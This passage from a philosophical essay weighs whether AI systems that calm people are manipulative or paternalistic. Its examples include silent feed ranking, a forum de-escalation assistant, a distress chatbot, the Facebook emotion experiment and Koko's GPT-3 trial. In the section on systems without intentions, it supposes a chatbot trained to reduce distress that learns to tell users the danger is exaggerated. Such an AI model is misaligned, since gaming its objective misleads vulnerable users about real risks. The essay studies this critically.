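Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* discusses an influential definition by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation is hidden influence. On their view, the people affected aren't aware of the influence, and couldn't easily become aware of it if they tried to understand what was affecting their decisions. If they do notice it, it is only attempted manipulation.

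Silent ranking seems to fit this definition almost perfectly, since most participants in the re-ranking experiment on X noticed no effect. The chatbot influences people openly. The forum assistant is visible to the father but hidden from the neighbours who read his posts, so on this definition it might manipulate them without manipulating him.

Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one case, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. Janice sees exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her, but she still comes to resent the left. An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative,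 as when a nurse assists at a patient's operation.

Klenk also objects more generally that this definition makes manipulation depend partly on whether the target finds out, when it should depend on what the manipulator does. Suppose a reporter reveals how the platform has been ranking posts about the water. By this definition, the platform would no longer be manipulating the residents who read the article, even though it would be treating them exactly as before. Klenk worries that governments might therefore try to end manipulation by educating the public instead of restraining companies.

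Defenders could say that manipulation is an attempt at hidden influence, so that it no longer matters who finds out. Whether the platform is manipulative would then depend on whether the company tried to conceal the ranking. A company that never thought to mention it might not count as manipulative, even though its users would be no better informed.

### Carelessness

Klenk himself proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. Manipulators may give good reasons, but they would have used the same method even if it revealed none. This account fits James, who argued honestly with Jacques but would presumably have been just as happy to use a bad argument that worked.

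On this definition, the platform is manipulating people. Its ranking formula subtracts points from angry posts because this lowers residents' anger, whether or not they have any reason to be calmer.

The chatbot isn't manipulating the woman if it mentions the clinic's opening hours because they bear on her worry. But the same words are manipulative if it chose them because such remarks tend to lower distress, and would have said something irrelevant or misleading if that worked better. This concern applies to chatbots that choose replies by their expected effect. The rule published by Quan and colleagues, for instance, does not depend on whether an emotion is justified.

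Klenk's definition is very broad. It covers a father who sings his baby a lullaby, because he doesn't care whether the song reveals any reasons for going to sleep, though he probably wouldn't call this manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate their children in this sense, as do officials who arrange people's choices to benefit them. For Klenk, calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong, and manipulating young children is probably often fine.

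### Manipulation that means well

Other philosophers also define manipulation so that it can be harmless or even kind. On the pleasurable-ends model, a manipulator deliberately changes people's feelings by making an action or product seem pleasant or unpleasant, while leaving them at least minimally free to refuse. According to legend, Frederick the Great had soldiers guard a potato field so that hungry Prussians would think potatoes were worth having. On this model, he would be a manipulator even though he helped them.

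Suzuki and Inaba's pop-up window, which invited users to imagine their followers smiling, fits the pleasurable-ends model well. Silent ranking fits it badly, because it doesn't present actions as pleasant or unpleasant. It would be strange to count a cheerful pop-up as manipulation but not a secret change to everybody's feed, so there is good reason to doubt the model, at least as a complete account.

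Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. He instead considers how closely a case resembles the clearest examples. The relevant features include whether the influence exploits people's psychological vulnerabilities, whether it is transparent, whether it has effects they don't want, and how far it departs from what they would expect. For many residents, silent ranking is at least opaque, unwanted in its effects, and unexpected. The chatbot reaches the woman when she is vulnerable, but otherwise has little in common with a clear case of manipulation such as a con artist's.

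Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. In Cohen's view, someone who uses a bit of charm to put an insecure guest at ease is manipulating the guest and making the evening nicer for everyone.

These broad definitions create a problem for the critic. If every emotional influence that doesn't work through reasons is manipulation, then the breathing exercise is manipulation, but so are lullabies and a host's charm, and it isn't plausible that all of these wrong people. A narrower definition that covers only trickery and hidden influence makes it much more plausible that manipulation wrongs people, but it excludes a good deal of calming. The critic's argument therefore can't establish that all three systems wrong the people they calm. It might still work against silent ranking, provided that manipulation can wrong people who are better off for it.

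### Wronging people who are better off

Philosophers call manipulation paternalistic when it is for the target's own good. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving isn't exploiting her, and she is almost certainly better off. Most people would probably forgive him, though many would also think it would have been better if he had found another way.

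Few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does. On that view, there would be no reason to prefer another way of calming people when manipulation is harmless. Suppose a calmer feed does a resident nothing but good. He misses no useful posts, still goes to the council meeting and sleeps better all week, but he is annoyed when he learns what the platform did. If manipulation were wrong only because of harm, he would have no reason to be annoyed.

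One explanation of his complaint is that manipulation undermines autonomy, roughly people's ability to run their own lives. But Irving helped Tonya carry out a decision she had made for herself, so he seems to have supported her autonomy overall. Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that some manipulation is a valuable part of life. Her main example is courtship.

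Renzo's answer fits the resident better. A paternalistic manipulator may sincerely adopt your happiness as a goal, but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Although the resident might have chosen to be calm this week, the platform made that decision for him.

Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so complaints like the resident's are really about that right. Perhaps the platform had promised to show him the latest posts from accounts he follows. If so, it broke its promise, and he could make the same complaint if the new ranking had made him angrier. This would be a good solution if every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringed a right that we have independent reason to believe in, but Gibert's critics doubt that. It is still useful to ask which right, if any, a particular system infringes. It is hard to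 think of one that the chatbot infringed when it helped the woman to sleep.

Even philosophers who think manipulation wrongs people seldom think it is always wrong overall. The standard example of manipulation that seems permissible is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One explanation is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Another is that it is wrong only *prima facie*, meaning we should presume it is wrong, but in some cases, probably including bluffing at poker, the presumption fails and nothing counts against it at all.

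If manipulation always counts against an action, the interrogator should use an honest method when one would work equally well. Likewise, the company should first remove the threat, report it to the police and warn the utility's staff, and should change other people's feeds only if that isn't enough. If the presumption against manipulation doesn't hold in emergencies, the company has no such reason to prefer honest methods.

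The platform's conduct is also harder to justify than the interrogator's. The interrogator manipulates the terrorist who hid the bomb, whose own wicked plan may be part of what excuses the manipulation. The platform changes the feeds of the entire town, though as far as we know only one resident has threatened anybody.

Noggle discusses a kind of benevolent manipulation closer to what the company might intend. Sometimes a person can reach a better state of mind only by going through a worse one. For example, a company might lower residents' justified anger for one dangerous weekend so that they can think clearly when they take the utility to court on Monday. Noggle thinks that manipulation degrades people, but that this isn't always decisive. Whether it is decisive here would depend on how important the final state is, whether there is another way to reach it, and how far short of the ideal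 people fall in the meantime. The company would also have to stop lowering their anger on Monday.

The critic's third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Manipulation usually gives people a reason to complain, even when it helps them, but there may be a good answer to their complaint. Whether the benefit or the person's consent can answer it is a separate question.

### Systems without intentions

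The platform's algorithm moves the father's post down, and the chatbot writes the sentence about the clinic. No one at either company makes these particular choices, so Noggle's definition is hard to apply, because it requires manipulators to intend to lead people astray.

The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some targeted behaviour. It may settle on methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The same could happen with a chatbot trained to lower users' distress. Suppose it learns that people relax when it tells them the danger is exaggerated, and starts telling everyone this. The company that trained it never meant to mislead anybody, and the chatbot may not have intentions.

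We could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that the chatbot isn't manipulating anyone. Many people will dislike both answers. As a compromise, some philosophers say machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". These descriptions may be accurate, but they leave open who, if anyone, has done something wrong.

It seems more useful to look at how careful the designers were. Marcia Baron argues that a human manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and they feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously mean them to. If Joan can manipulate her relatives without realising it, a company can do the same to its users. Farina also thinks negligence is enough. On this approach, the company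 that trained the chatbot is responsible if it didn't check what the chatbot had learned to say.

A benevolent aim doesn't settle the matter either. Someone can want to help you and still trick you, hide things from you or not care whether you have reasons to feel better. The sympathetic company that lowered anger it knew to be justified was manipulating people on Noggle's definition, even though it was trying to protect them. Barnhill's definition gives benefits more weight, because it adds that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably so in the circumstances. Even that definition depends on whether people benefit, not on whether the company hoped they would.

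Farina does allow for help that people would welcome. Someone who can't control the intensity of an emotion that has led to dangerous behaviour might prefer an application that warned him or steered him away from it. This could justify calming the man who made the threat, if he wanted the help. It wouldn't justify calming his neighbours, who were angry but in no danger of hurting anyone.

The platform's engineers might say they can't avoid influencing people's feelings, because some post has to come first. Defenders of "nudges", small changes to how choices are presented that steer people towards better ones, often make this argument about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the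 door.

The story shows that an influence can be wrong even when some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that every deliberate bump is wrong, since Jones could lean deliberately to shield a child from the crowd. Similarly, the platform must put the posts in some order, but it still has to justify the order it chose.

### Which systems manipulate people

The table gives the verdict of each definition on the three systems. The column for the forum assistant concerns its effect on the father.

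| Manipulation is... | Silent ranking | Forum assistant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that involves no deliberation | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Partly | The breathing exercise, but not the advice |
| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | Yes, if the company thinks the anger is justified | Yes, if the company thinks so and means to reduce his anger | No, if it only quiets a worry she can't act on tonight |
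| Pressure short of coercion | No | Slightly, and more if it keeps asking | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes, unless the designers care whether it shows him a reason to change the wording | The exercise, and the advice if any soothing remark would have done |
| Making an option seem pleasant or unpleasant | Doubtful | Only if it makes the gentler wording attractive | Perhaps, if it makes resting seem attractive |

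Silent ranking is manipulation on four of the seven definitions if the company recognises that the anger is justified, which the utility's emails make hard to deny. Two of the other three definitions offer little defence. One counts an influence as manipulation only if it involves no deliberation, so hardly anything would qualify. The other defines manipulation as pressure, but most philosophers who discuss pressure think there are other forms of manipulation too.

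The chatbot is clearly manipulating the woman only under the two broadest definitions, mainly because of the breathing exercise, which she understood and wanted. Lullabies are also manipulation under those definitions, so meeting them is little reason for complaint. But if the company told it to discourage people from calling the utility, the chatbot would be hiding something from her, even if its tone stayed just as gentle.

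The forum assistant is the hardest to classify because so much depends on its details. It would be easier to defend if it explained why it suggested a change, kept the accusation in the new sentence and stopped once the father refused. Keeping the accusation would also address the worry about his neighbours, who would still learn what he believes the managers knew.

The platform is harder to fix. If the company announced that it was ranking angry posts about the water lower, its influence would no longer be hidden. But it would still be lowering people's anger without regard to whether they had reason to be angry, so on Klenk's definition it would still be manipulating them.

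## Paternalism and consent

A company accused of manipulating people may reply that it made them better off, or that they had agreed to what it did. The first reply is a defense of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their consent. If the second reply is true, the company did not act paternalistically, because the people consented.

### What counts as paternalism

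In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if:

1. it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. that person has not consented to it; and
3. the first party does it only because they believe it will benefit that person.

The chatbot in the water case doesn't meet the second condition, because the woman asked it to help her sleep. The platform does, because the residents whose feeds it quietly changed have neither agreed nor refused, and Dworkin counts people who are unaware of what is happening as not consenting. *Internal and External Paternalism* words the condition to include interference that is merely indifferent to what someone values, which fits a company that never asked the residents.

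The first condition is harder to apply. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include threats, lies, and withholding information that a person has a right to. So we may have to decide what residents have a right to see before we can say whether hiding a post is paternalistic. They have a much stronger claim to see a list of the affected streets than a neighbour's joke about the managers.

Calming someone may also leave all their choices open. In *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, Stokke discusses police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, though they know his death was slow and painful. They regulate her emotions by sparing her some grief. Under Simon Clarke's definition, paternalism involves closing off an option or choosing for someone who can't choose, and the officers do neither. Stokke suggests that they may still interfere with the widow's autonomy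 in a broader sense, because they distort her view of her own life. This seems right. A resident who goes through the town's worst week believing that her neighbours hardly minded has a similar complaint, even if she would have done nothing differently.

### Calming some people to protect others

Stokke distinguishes paternalism from protecting other people. If I stop you from walking onto a frozen lake because I fear you will drown, that may be paternalism, but taking your gun because you are about to shoot someone isn't, because I am protecting your victim.

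The platform in the water case ranks angry posts lower to protect the utility's staff. By Dworkin's definition this isn't paternalism, so the platform can't defend itself by saying that calm is good for the residents. But Stokke notes that Seana Shiffrin allows an act to be paternalistic towards one person even when it aims to benefit another. Some residents might well feel that the platform had treated them like children, whoever it was protecting.

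Either way, the company needs to argue that it prevented harm to others. John Stuart Mill thought this was the only purpose for which society could rightfully use power over people against their will. His principle most obviously applies to people who are likely to do harm, and only one resident has made a threat. But we sometimes restrict innocent people for the sake of others' safety. Police who close a road because of a bomb threat hold up thousands of drivers who have done nothing wrong. Most drivers would accept this if the threat was credible, the closure kept people safe and the road soon reopened.

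The platform has a weaker case than the police. Calming the neighbours may not make the man who threatened the staff less dangerous, and Stray and colleagues found that their rankers did not change support for partisan violence. Drivers can also see a roadblock, ask how long it will last and complain about it.

There are often several reasons for a policy. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, gives the example of seatbelt laws, which protect drivers but also reduce healthcare costs for everyone else. She recommends calling individual reasons paternalistic, rather than whole policies. If a company gives residents a calmer feed both to protect staff and to benefit the residents, we can then ask whether each reason would justify the feed by itself. Otherwise the company could switch to one reason whenever somebody challenged the other.

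### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back by force for long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him anyway. (Lichtenberg uses "soft paternalism" for something else, the use of nudges, which comes up below.)

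A de-escalation assistant could practice soft paternalism well. Suppose that at midnight a resident is about to post a manager's home address, and the assistant asks whether he has considered that he might lose his job over it. If he has, soft paternalism doesn't justify stopping him for his own sake. The forum could still refuse to publish the address in order to protect the manager.

Silent ranking, by contrast, involves no check on whether the residents know what they are doing, and it gives them no chance to show that they do. The best way to help the man at the bridge is to tell him the fact he lacks, but a feed that hides posts about the water leaves people knowing less.

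A defender might reply that angry people aren't acting fully voluntarily, so calming them restores their self-control. Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism allows intervention when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, by giving information or pointing out flaws in their reasoning, but it requires us to respect any voluntary choice they then make. Someone in a blind rage may qualify for such help, but a resident who has been angry for four days, has read the emails and is writing a speech for the council meeting does not. Most of the platform's angry users are probably more like her.

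Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects how people pursue their goals, from strong paternalism, which overrides the goals themselves. A calmer feed at night would help a resident who wants to sleep but keeps reading about the water until three in the morning. Her neighbour would rather lose a week's sleep than miss anything, so calming him would replace his priorities with the company's. A single ranking penalty treats both residents the same way.

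### Whether benefit is enough

Dworkin argues that any sensible view has to distinguish between helping people at their request and forcing help on them. A calmer feed may therefore be objectionable even if it really does people good and hurts nobody else. Dworkin finds the opposite view very implausible because it ignores how the good comes about.

Kantians often reject paternalism altogether because they think overriding an adult's decisions treats that person as a means to their own good. Others think making one's own decisions is part of a good life. If so, improving someone's mood by overriding their decisions may not leave them better off overall. Measuring how residents feel can't settle whether it does, because people disagree about how much mood matters compared with making one's own decisions.

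Contractualism, a less absolute approach, permits interference that we would all agree to if we had suitable knowledge and motives. Dworkin's example is a short intervention to stop someone from killing themselves while others find out whether they are depressed. We know that depression could affect any of us, so we have reason to accept a rule allowing this in advance. This is a fairly good argument for moving a suicidal user's conversation to a more cautious model, as OpenAI does. It is much harder to believe that everyone would agree to let a company make them less angry about contaminated water.

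Mill also worried, on practical grounds, that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. He thought ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Lichtenberg objects that people are often ignorant of their circumstances and deceive themselves about their own good. She is right, but Mill's worry applies especially strongly to these systems because software is so poor at detecting what individuals feel.

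### The nudge defence

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the cafeteria argument, which holds that some influence is unavoidable. In their version, Carolyn runs food services for a city's schools, and pupils eat more of whatever comes first. Her options for arranging the food resemble a platform's options for ranking posts.

| Carolyn could arrange the food | A platform could rank posts |
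|---|---|
| To make the most money | By predicted engagement |
| At random | At random |
| To match what pupils would choose on their own | By what users say they want to see |
| To make pupils healthier | To make users calmer |

Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudging people towards what they themselves would judge to be good for them. A nudge must not forbid any option or significantly change what it costs. They call this policy libertarian paternalism because it keeps every option open while aiming at the person's own good.

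For feeds, the first step of this argument is very strong. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking made readers angrier than a feed of recent posts from the accounts they followed, so a company that refuses to consider mood will still affect it. A purely chronological feed would favour people who post all day. Ranking by what users want doesn't avoid the problem either, because, as Lichtenberg points out, what people want depends partly on what others show them.

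Chatbots can't be neutral even when they stick to facts. Lichtenberg retells a story by the lawyer William Simon, whose client Mrs Jones, a housekeeper, had to decide whether to accept a plea deal after a minor traffic accident. Simon listed the deal's advantages, then its disadvantages, and ended by saying that accepting "wouldn't be total justice". Mrs Jones was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but ended with the disadvantages of a trial and gave slightly more detail about the small chance of jail. Mrs Jones took the deal. A chatbot advising a resident about the utility would also have to put its points in some order.

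A platform can't avoid affecting people's moods, but that doesn't make silent ranking a nudge. In a cafeteria, pupils still walk past the chips when they are placed last. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a hostile post could drop so far that many participants would never have scrolled down to it. The post was still available, but people couldn't choose to read it if they didn't know it was there. A platform would come closer to a nudge if it grouped the demoted posts under a visible heading that people could open.

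The defence also assumes that people would judge a calmer feed to be good for them. Users in Milli's study supported this when they said they wanted fewer of the political posts that the engagement formula chose, but participants in Stray's study reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankers. Many people probably want two things that conflict. Lichtenberg wants to eat cake and also to be healthy in old age, and a resident may want a quiet evening and also want to know everything about the water. A company that calms her can truthfully claim to serve one of her wishes, but this doesn't show that she would put that wish first.

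Calling something a nudge doesn't show that it is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's list of nudges includes reminders and warnings, but also subliminal messages urging people to eat healthily.

### Effects that somebody aims at

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that surroundings always influence people, but they deny that this excuses deliberate influence. They argue that anyone who intentionally shapes another person's choices imposes their will on that person. The weather can make the residents gloomy, but it doesn't impose anyone's will on them. Hausman and Welch would prefer Carolyn to put signs with nutritional information next to the food.

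Lichtenberg replies that the food still has to be in some order, with or without signs. She also doubts that a nudge goes against someone's will if it serves something that person wants. Even if imposing one's will counts against an act, she adds, the act may still be justified. If we refuse to let people choose what influences us, we are left with whatever influences happen to exist, which are often bad.

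Her reply works well against engagement ranking. A company that knows its formula makes people angry, and keeps it because it makes money, can't claim to be as blameless as the weather. Hausman and Welch are still right that an aim makes a difference, because a system with an aim can be adjusted when people resist it. Suppose residents start sharing news about the water as photographs of handwritten notes, which the platform's software can't read. A company whose engagement formula angered people by accident would have no reason to respond. A company that wanted a calm town would notice that anger was rising again, train its software to read handwriting and increase the penalty, so it would be working against the residents even if it meant well.

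### Approval that the calming produced

Suppose the platform surveys residents a week later, and 80 per cent say they are glad the feed was calmer. Some may approve only because the feed worked and left them thinking they had missed very little.

We can't dismiss all approval of this kind. A patient who wakes up without pain after an operation approves of it because it worked, and nobody discounts her opinion. But she still knows what was wrong with her and what the surgeon did about it. A resident's approval of the feed is less trustworthy because the feed took away some of the information she needed to judge it. The company could fix this by showing her the posts it moved down and asking her again.

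Anger can distort people's answers too. At the height of the crisis, a furious resident might refuse anything calming because it felt like letting the managers off. Lichtenberg suggests that a good default may be the one a person would prefer with full information and enough time and mental energy to think about it. A company could better estimate that preference by asking people before any crisis, and again afterwards once it had shown them the hidden posts. If approval fell from 80 per cent to 30 per cent after people read the posts, the first figure would be very weak evidence of their informed preference.

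### Four kinds of agreement

Actual consent would avoid much of this guesswork about what people would want. But companies use the word for several different things.

| Kind of agreement | What the person knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | That the platform orders posts and uses data | The terms may not mention mood, and refusing means leaving |
| Opting in to a calmer feed | What the setting does, before it starts | Agreeing to less hostility in general may not cover a local emergency |
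| Agreeing in advance to be calmed later | The kind of occasion, but not the details | The person may object when the time comes |
| Approving afterwards | What happened, if somebody explains it | It is too late to refuse |

Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, criticise researchers for assuming that people consent to an experiment by accepting a platform's terms. The assumption is more reasonable for research such as *Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring*, which relied on the terms of the peer-support platform TalkLife. Those terms cover research on users' anonymised data. Researchers need a more specific agreement before they reorder a feed to change its readers' mood, because this affects people's day in a way that reading their old, anonymised posts does not.

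Opting in is the clearest way to give consent, and it is very different from failing to opt out. Lichtenberg cites figures on organ donation. In five European countries that presumed consent, over 99 per cent of people counted as donors, while in countries where people had to sign up, the share ranged from 4.25 per cent in Denmark to 27.5 per cent in the Netherlands. In an online experiment, 42 per cent agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82 per cent remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent agreed when they had to choose with no default. So if a platform turned on a calmer feed for everyone and nearly everyone left it on, its operators still would not know whether users wanted it. They would learn much more by requiring users to choose.

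Asking for permission in conversation is convenient for a chatbot but risky. *Augmenting research consent*, a paper on using language models to explain clinical research to possible participants, warns that a model that tailors its replies may manipulate people into agreeing, which would undermine their consent. The same could happen when a chatbot asks a frightened person whether she would like to feel calmer. A question worded the same way for everyone would be safer.

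People sometimes have good reason to agree now to something they may resist later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be released. A modern example is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Someone who regrets messages he sent in a rage could ask an AI assistant to hold any message he writes after midnight until the morning.

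His request is easy to respect because it is narrow. But a resident who ticked a box in January that said "help me stay calm", with football and national politics in mind, has hardly agreed to see fewer posts about the water when she learns about it in June. Advance consent should therefore name the occasions it covers and expire after a while. People should usually also be able to withdraw it, perhaps after a short delay so that it still has some force. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all their later freedom. An irrevocable agreement to let a company manage one's anger would have a little of the same problem.

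Approval afterwards isn't really consent, because someone else has already made the decision. It can still matter, as forgiveness does, but people can't approve of something they never hear about. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30 per cent of papers in this area mention debriefing, or explaining an experiment to its participants afterwards.

### The dispute over the Facebook experiment

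Kramer and colleagues wrote in their report on the Facebook experiment that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy. According to *In re*, a page on the case by the American privacy group EPIC, the policy in force during the experiment did not mention research, testing or analysis. Facebook added these words in May 2012, four months later. The company answered that accepting its policy counted as consent whether or not the policy used the word "research" (Vincent 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*).

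Both versions of Facebook's policy listed what the company could do with information it received from users. Neither addressed changing what users saw in order to affect how they felt. Kramer and colleagues based their claim of consent on the fact that software had counted the emotional words, so no researcher had read anyone's posts. This is a good answer to privacy concerns, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to be influenced.

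The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained that Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its human research programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the American rules for research on people. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, alleging that Facebook had deceived its users.

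The Benton Institute's *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* summarises another argument made in the experiment's defence, that everyone on the internet constantly runs A/B tests, which show different versions of something to different users. This defence is weak because a critic can consistently object to those tests too. Straub and colleagues note that companies' own tests often get even less ethical oversight than academic ones.

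The bioethicist Michelle Meyer made a better version of the argument in a *Nature* statement that 32 other ethicists signed. They called the experiment controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that nobody is better off if we let companies study people for profit and punish them only when they publish the results. This is a strong reason not to single out published research, because secrecy would leave the public knowing less about what platforms can do. But it doesn't show that the users consented, and a company could have asked for volunteers and still published the results.

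The experiment is also a useful test of whether good effects can replace consent. Some users saw fewer negative posts and went on to write slightly more cheerfully. Their feeds were a little like the calmer ones that well-meaning companies might want to provide. But these users had consented to no more than those who saw fewer positive posts, so they have just as much reason to object to not being asked, even if they have less to object to otherwise.

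### What Koko's users were told

Koko is a free service where people ask for emotional support and other users reply. For a few days in October 2022, it let users draft their replies with GPT-3. They could edit, send or reject each draft. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages written this way. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that people had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times had halved. He added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work".

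Many readers took this to mean that Koko had secretly sent distressed people machine-written messages of sympathy. Morris said they had misunderstood. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said that he had meant himself and his team by "people" in his post, that Koko had described the feature when users joined, and that each such message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist revised its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), to include the note.

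If Morris is right, the most serious accusation is false, because recipients could see that a bot had been involved. But his account is the main evidence for this, and it leaves much unclear. He also called the feature "opt-in", but there he was describing the offer to people writing replies. *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (Grohol, 2023) argues that the note was cryptic and that the people receiving support had no real way to opt out. Someone who reads such a note underneath a message has already received the message. The person who chose to use the bot couldn't consent on behalf of the person asking for help.

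Koko did not submit the trial to an ethics board, and Morris said it was exempt from informed consent requirements. John Torous, a psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that people who seek mental health support are vulnerable and that anyone trying new technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Disclosure wouldn't have been difficult. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a trial with Afghan women, the researchers explained the study and obtained informed consent before it began. The chatbot was called "ChatBot" and stated at the start of every conversation that it was not human. The researchers had no workable way to seek ethical approval in Afghanistan, so they obtained it from Kyoto University.

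### Whether influence survives disclosure

The re-ranking experiments suggest that calming people can work even when they know about it, though a company might worry that it won't. The participants on X had agreed to have their feeds changed, and the calmer feeds still made them less angry while they scrolled. Suzuki and Inaba's pop-up windows were visible, and one of them still made people less willing to share false posts. If Koko's messages did carry their note, people rated them highly anyway, though some may not have noticed it.

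None of these studies compared the same influence with and without disclosure, so the effects might have been larger if the influence had been secret. Participants also knew less than a fully informed user would, because they had agreed that software might change their feeds but saw no labels on the posts it moved. Still, their agreement was enough to make the experiments fair to them, and it did not ruin the results, so it is hard for a platform to argue that it has to act secretly.

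If residents switched off a calming feature as soon as they learned of it, this would usually be a sign they didn't want it. But some might switch it off only because they resented being steered, and might have gladly chosen it if the company had asked first.

### What the British public thinks

*On manipulation by emotional AI* reports a representative survey of 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom. The survey asked about ten uses of technology that tries to measure emotions, and most of them made a majority of respondents uncomfortable. People most disliked the use of faked videos and automated accounts to make political messages more emotionally powerful. Only 19 per cent were comfortable with this and 59 per cent were not.

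The paper doesn't report in detail on any use that involves calming adults. The closest is a toy that listens to a child's voice and might try to cheer the child up. 38 per cent of people were comfortable with this, 34 per cent were uncomfortable and 28 per cent were unsure. But 63 per cent were concerned about what the toy would say or advise, and 68 per cent about where the data would go. Many people who didn't object to the toy itself therefore still worried about who would control it.

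The wording may have increased these last figures a little. People had to say whether they agreed with statements that began "I would have concerns" and named a specific danger, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. A company also can't learn from the survey whether its own users consent. Even if 90 per cent of a town wanted a calmer feed, the other 10 per cent would not have agreed to one.

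### People who cannot be asked

Suppose the platform explains the calmer feed, asks each resident to choose, and turns it on only for the 30,000 who say yes. The other 10,000 keep their old feeds but still live among people who now see and share fewer angry posts and perhaps feel less angry themselves. If emotions spread online, some of the calm will reach people who refused it, as well as relatives in other cities who never had the choice. Kramer and colleagues described contagion as something that happens to people without their awareness, so these people may not know there is any influence to refuse.

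The users who said yes can't consent for them or for the father, whose accusation now reaches fewer readers because of a setting other people chose. Similarly, the volunteers in the re-ranking studies could agree to changes in their own feeds but not on behalf of the people whose posts moved down.

Changing one person's emotions can affect other people, but it would be absurd to require consent from everyone affected, since nobody could then see a therapist without asking their friends. People are also free to stop reading someone's posts, even if the writer wants an audience. Their separate choices can still produce a result that none of them chose. For example, a resident who turned down a feed designed to calm its users because she wanted a crowd at the council meeting may find that most of the people she was counting on accepted it and stayed at home.

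## Calming anger that is justified

Someone can agree to a calmer feed, feel better for it and still lose something if she was right to be angry. A fear of flying is usually out of proportion to the danger, so getting over it corrects a mistake, but a resident who stops being angry at the water managers hasn't corrected any mistake, because they did what she was angry about.

### Emotions that fit their objects

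Philosophers call an emotion fitting, or apt, when it matches its object. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Envy has the wrong shape if you envy a rival for a talent he doesn't have. It has the wrong size if he has the talent but you envy him far more than the talent warrants.

An emotion can be a fitting response to what happened and still be bad for the person who feels it. Grief is a fitting response to a death even if the mourner can't work for a month. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) imagines an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to get angry because her anger will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but that doesn't affect whether he deserves her anger, and his warning gives her another reason to be angry.

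Srinivasan thinks anger differs from disappointment because an angry person sees what happened as a moral violation, not just something unwelcome. Anger is apt only if the violation really happened and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. The father in the water case seems to meet all four conditions. Suppose another resident hears a convincing but false rumour that a junior engineer hid the test results. Her anger at the engineer is excusable, but it isn't apt, because he did nothing wrong.

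### Why apt anger might be worth having

Srinivasan begins with a debate at Cambridge in 1965 between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what white Americans had done to black Americans. Buckley agreed that the situation was terrible, but warned that black anger would meet with white violence and so would only hurt black people. Srinivasan calls this kind of advice the counterproductivity critique. Her reply runs roughly as follows:

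1. Anger can be apt even when it makes things worse.
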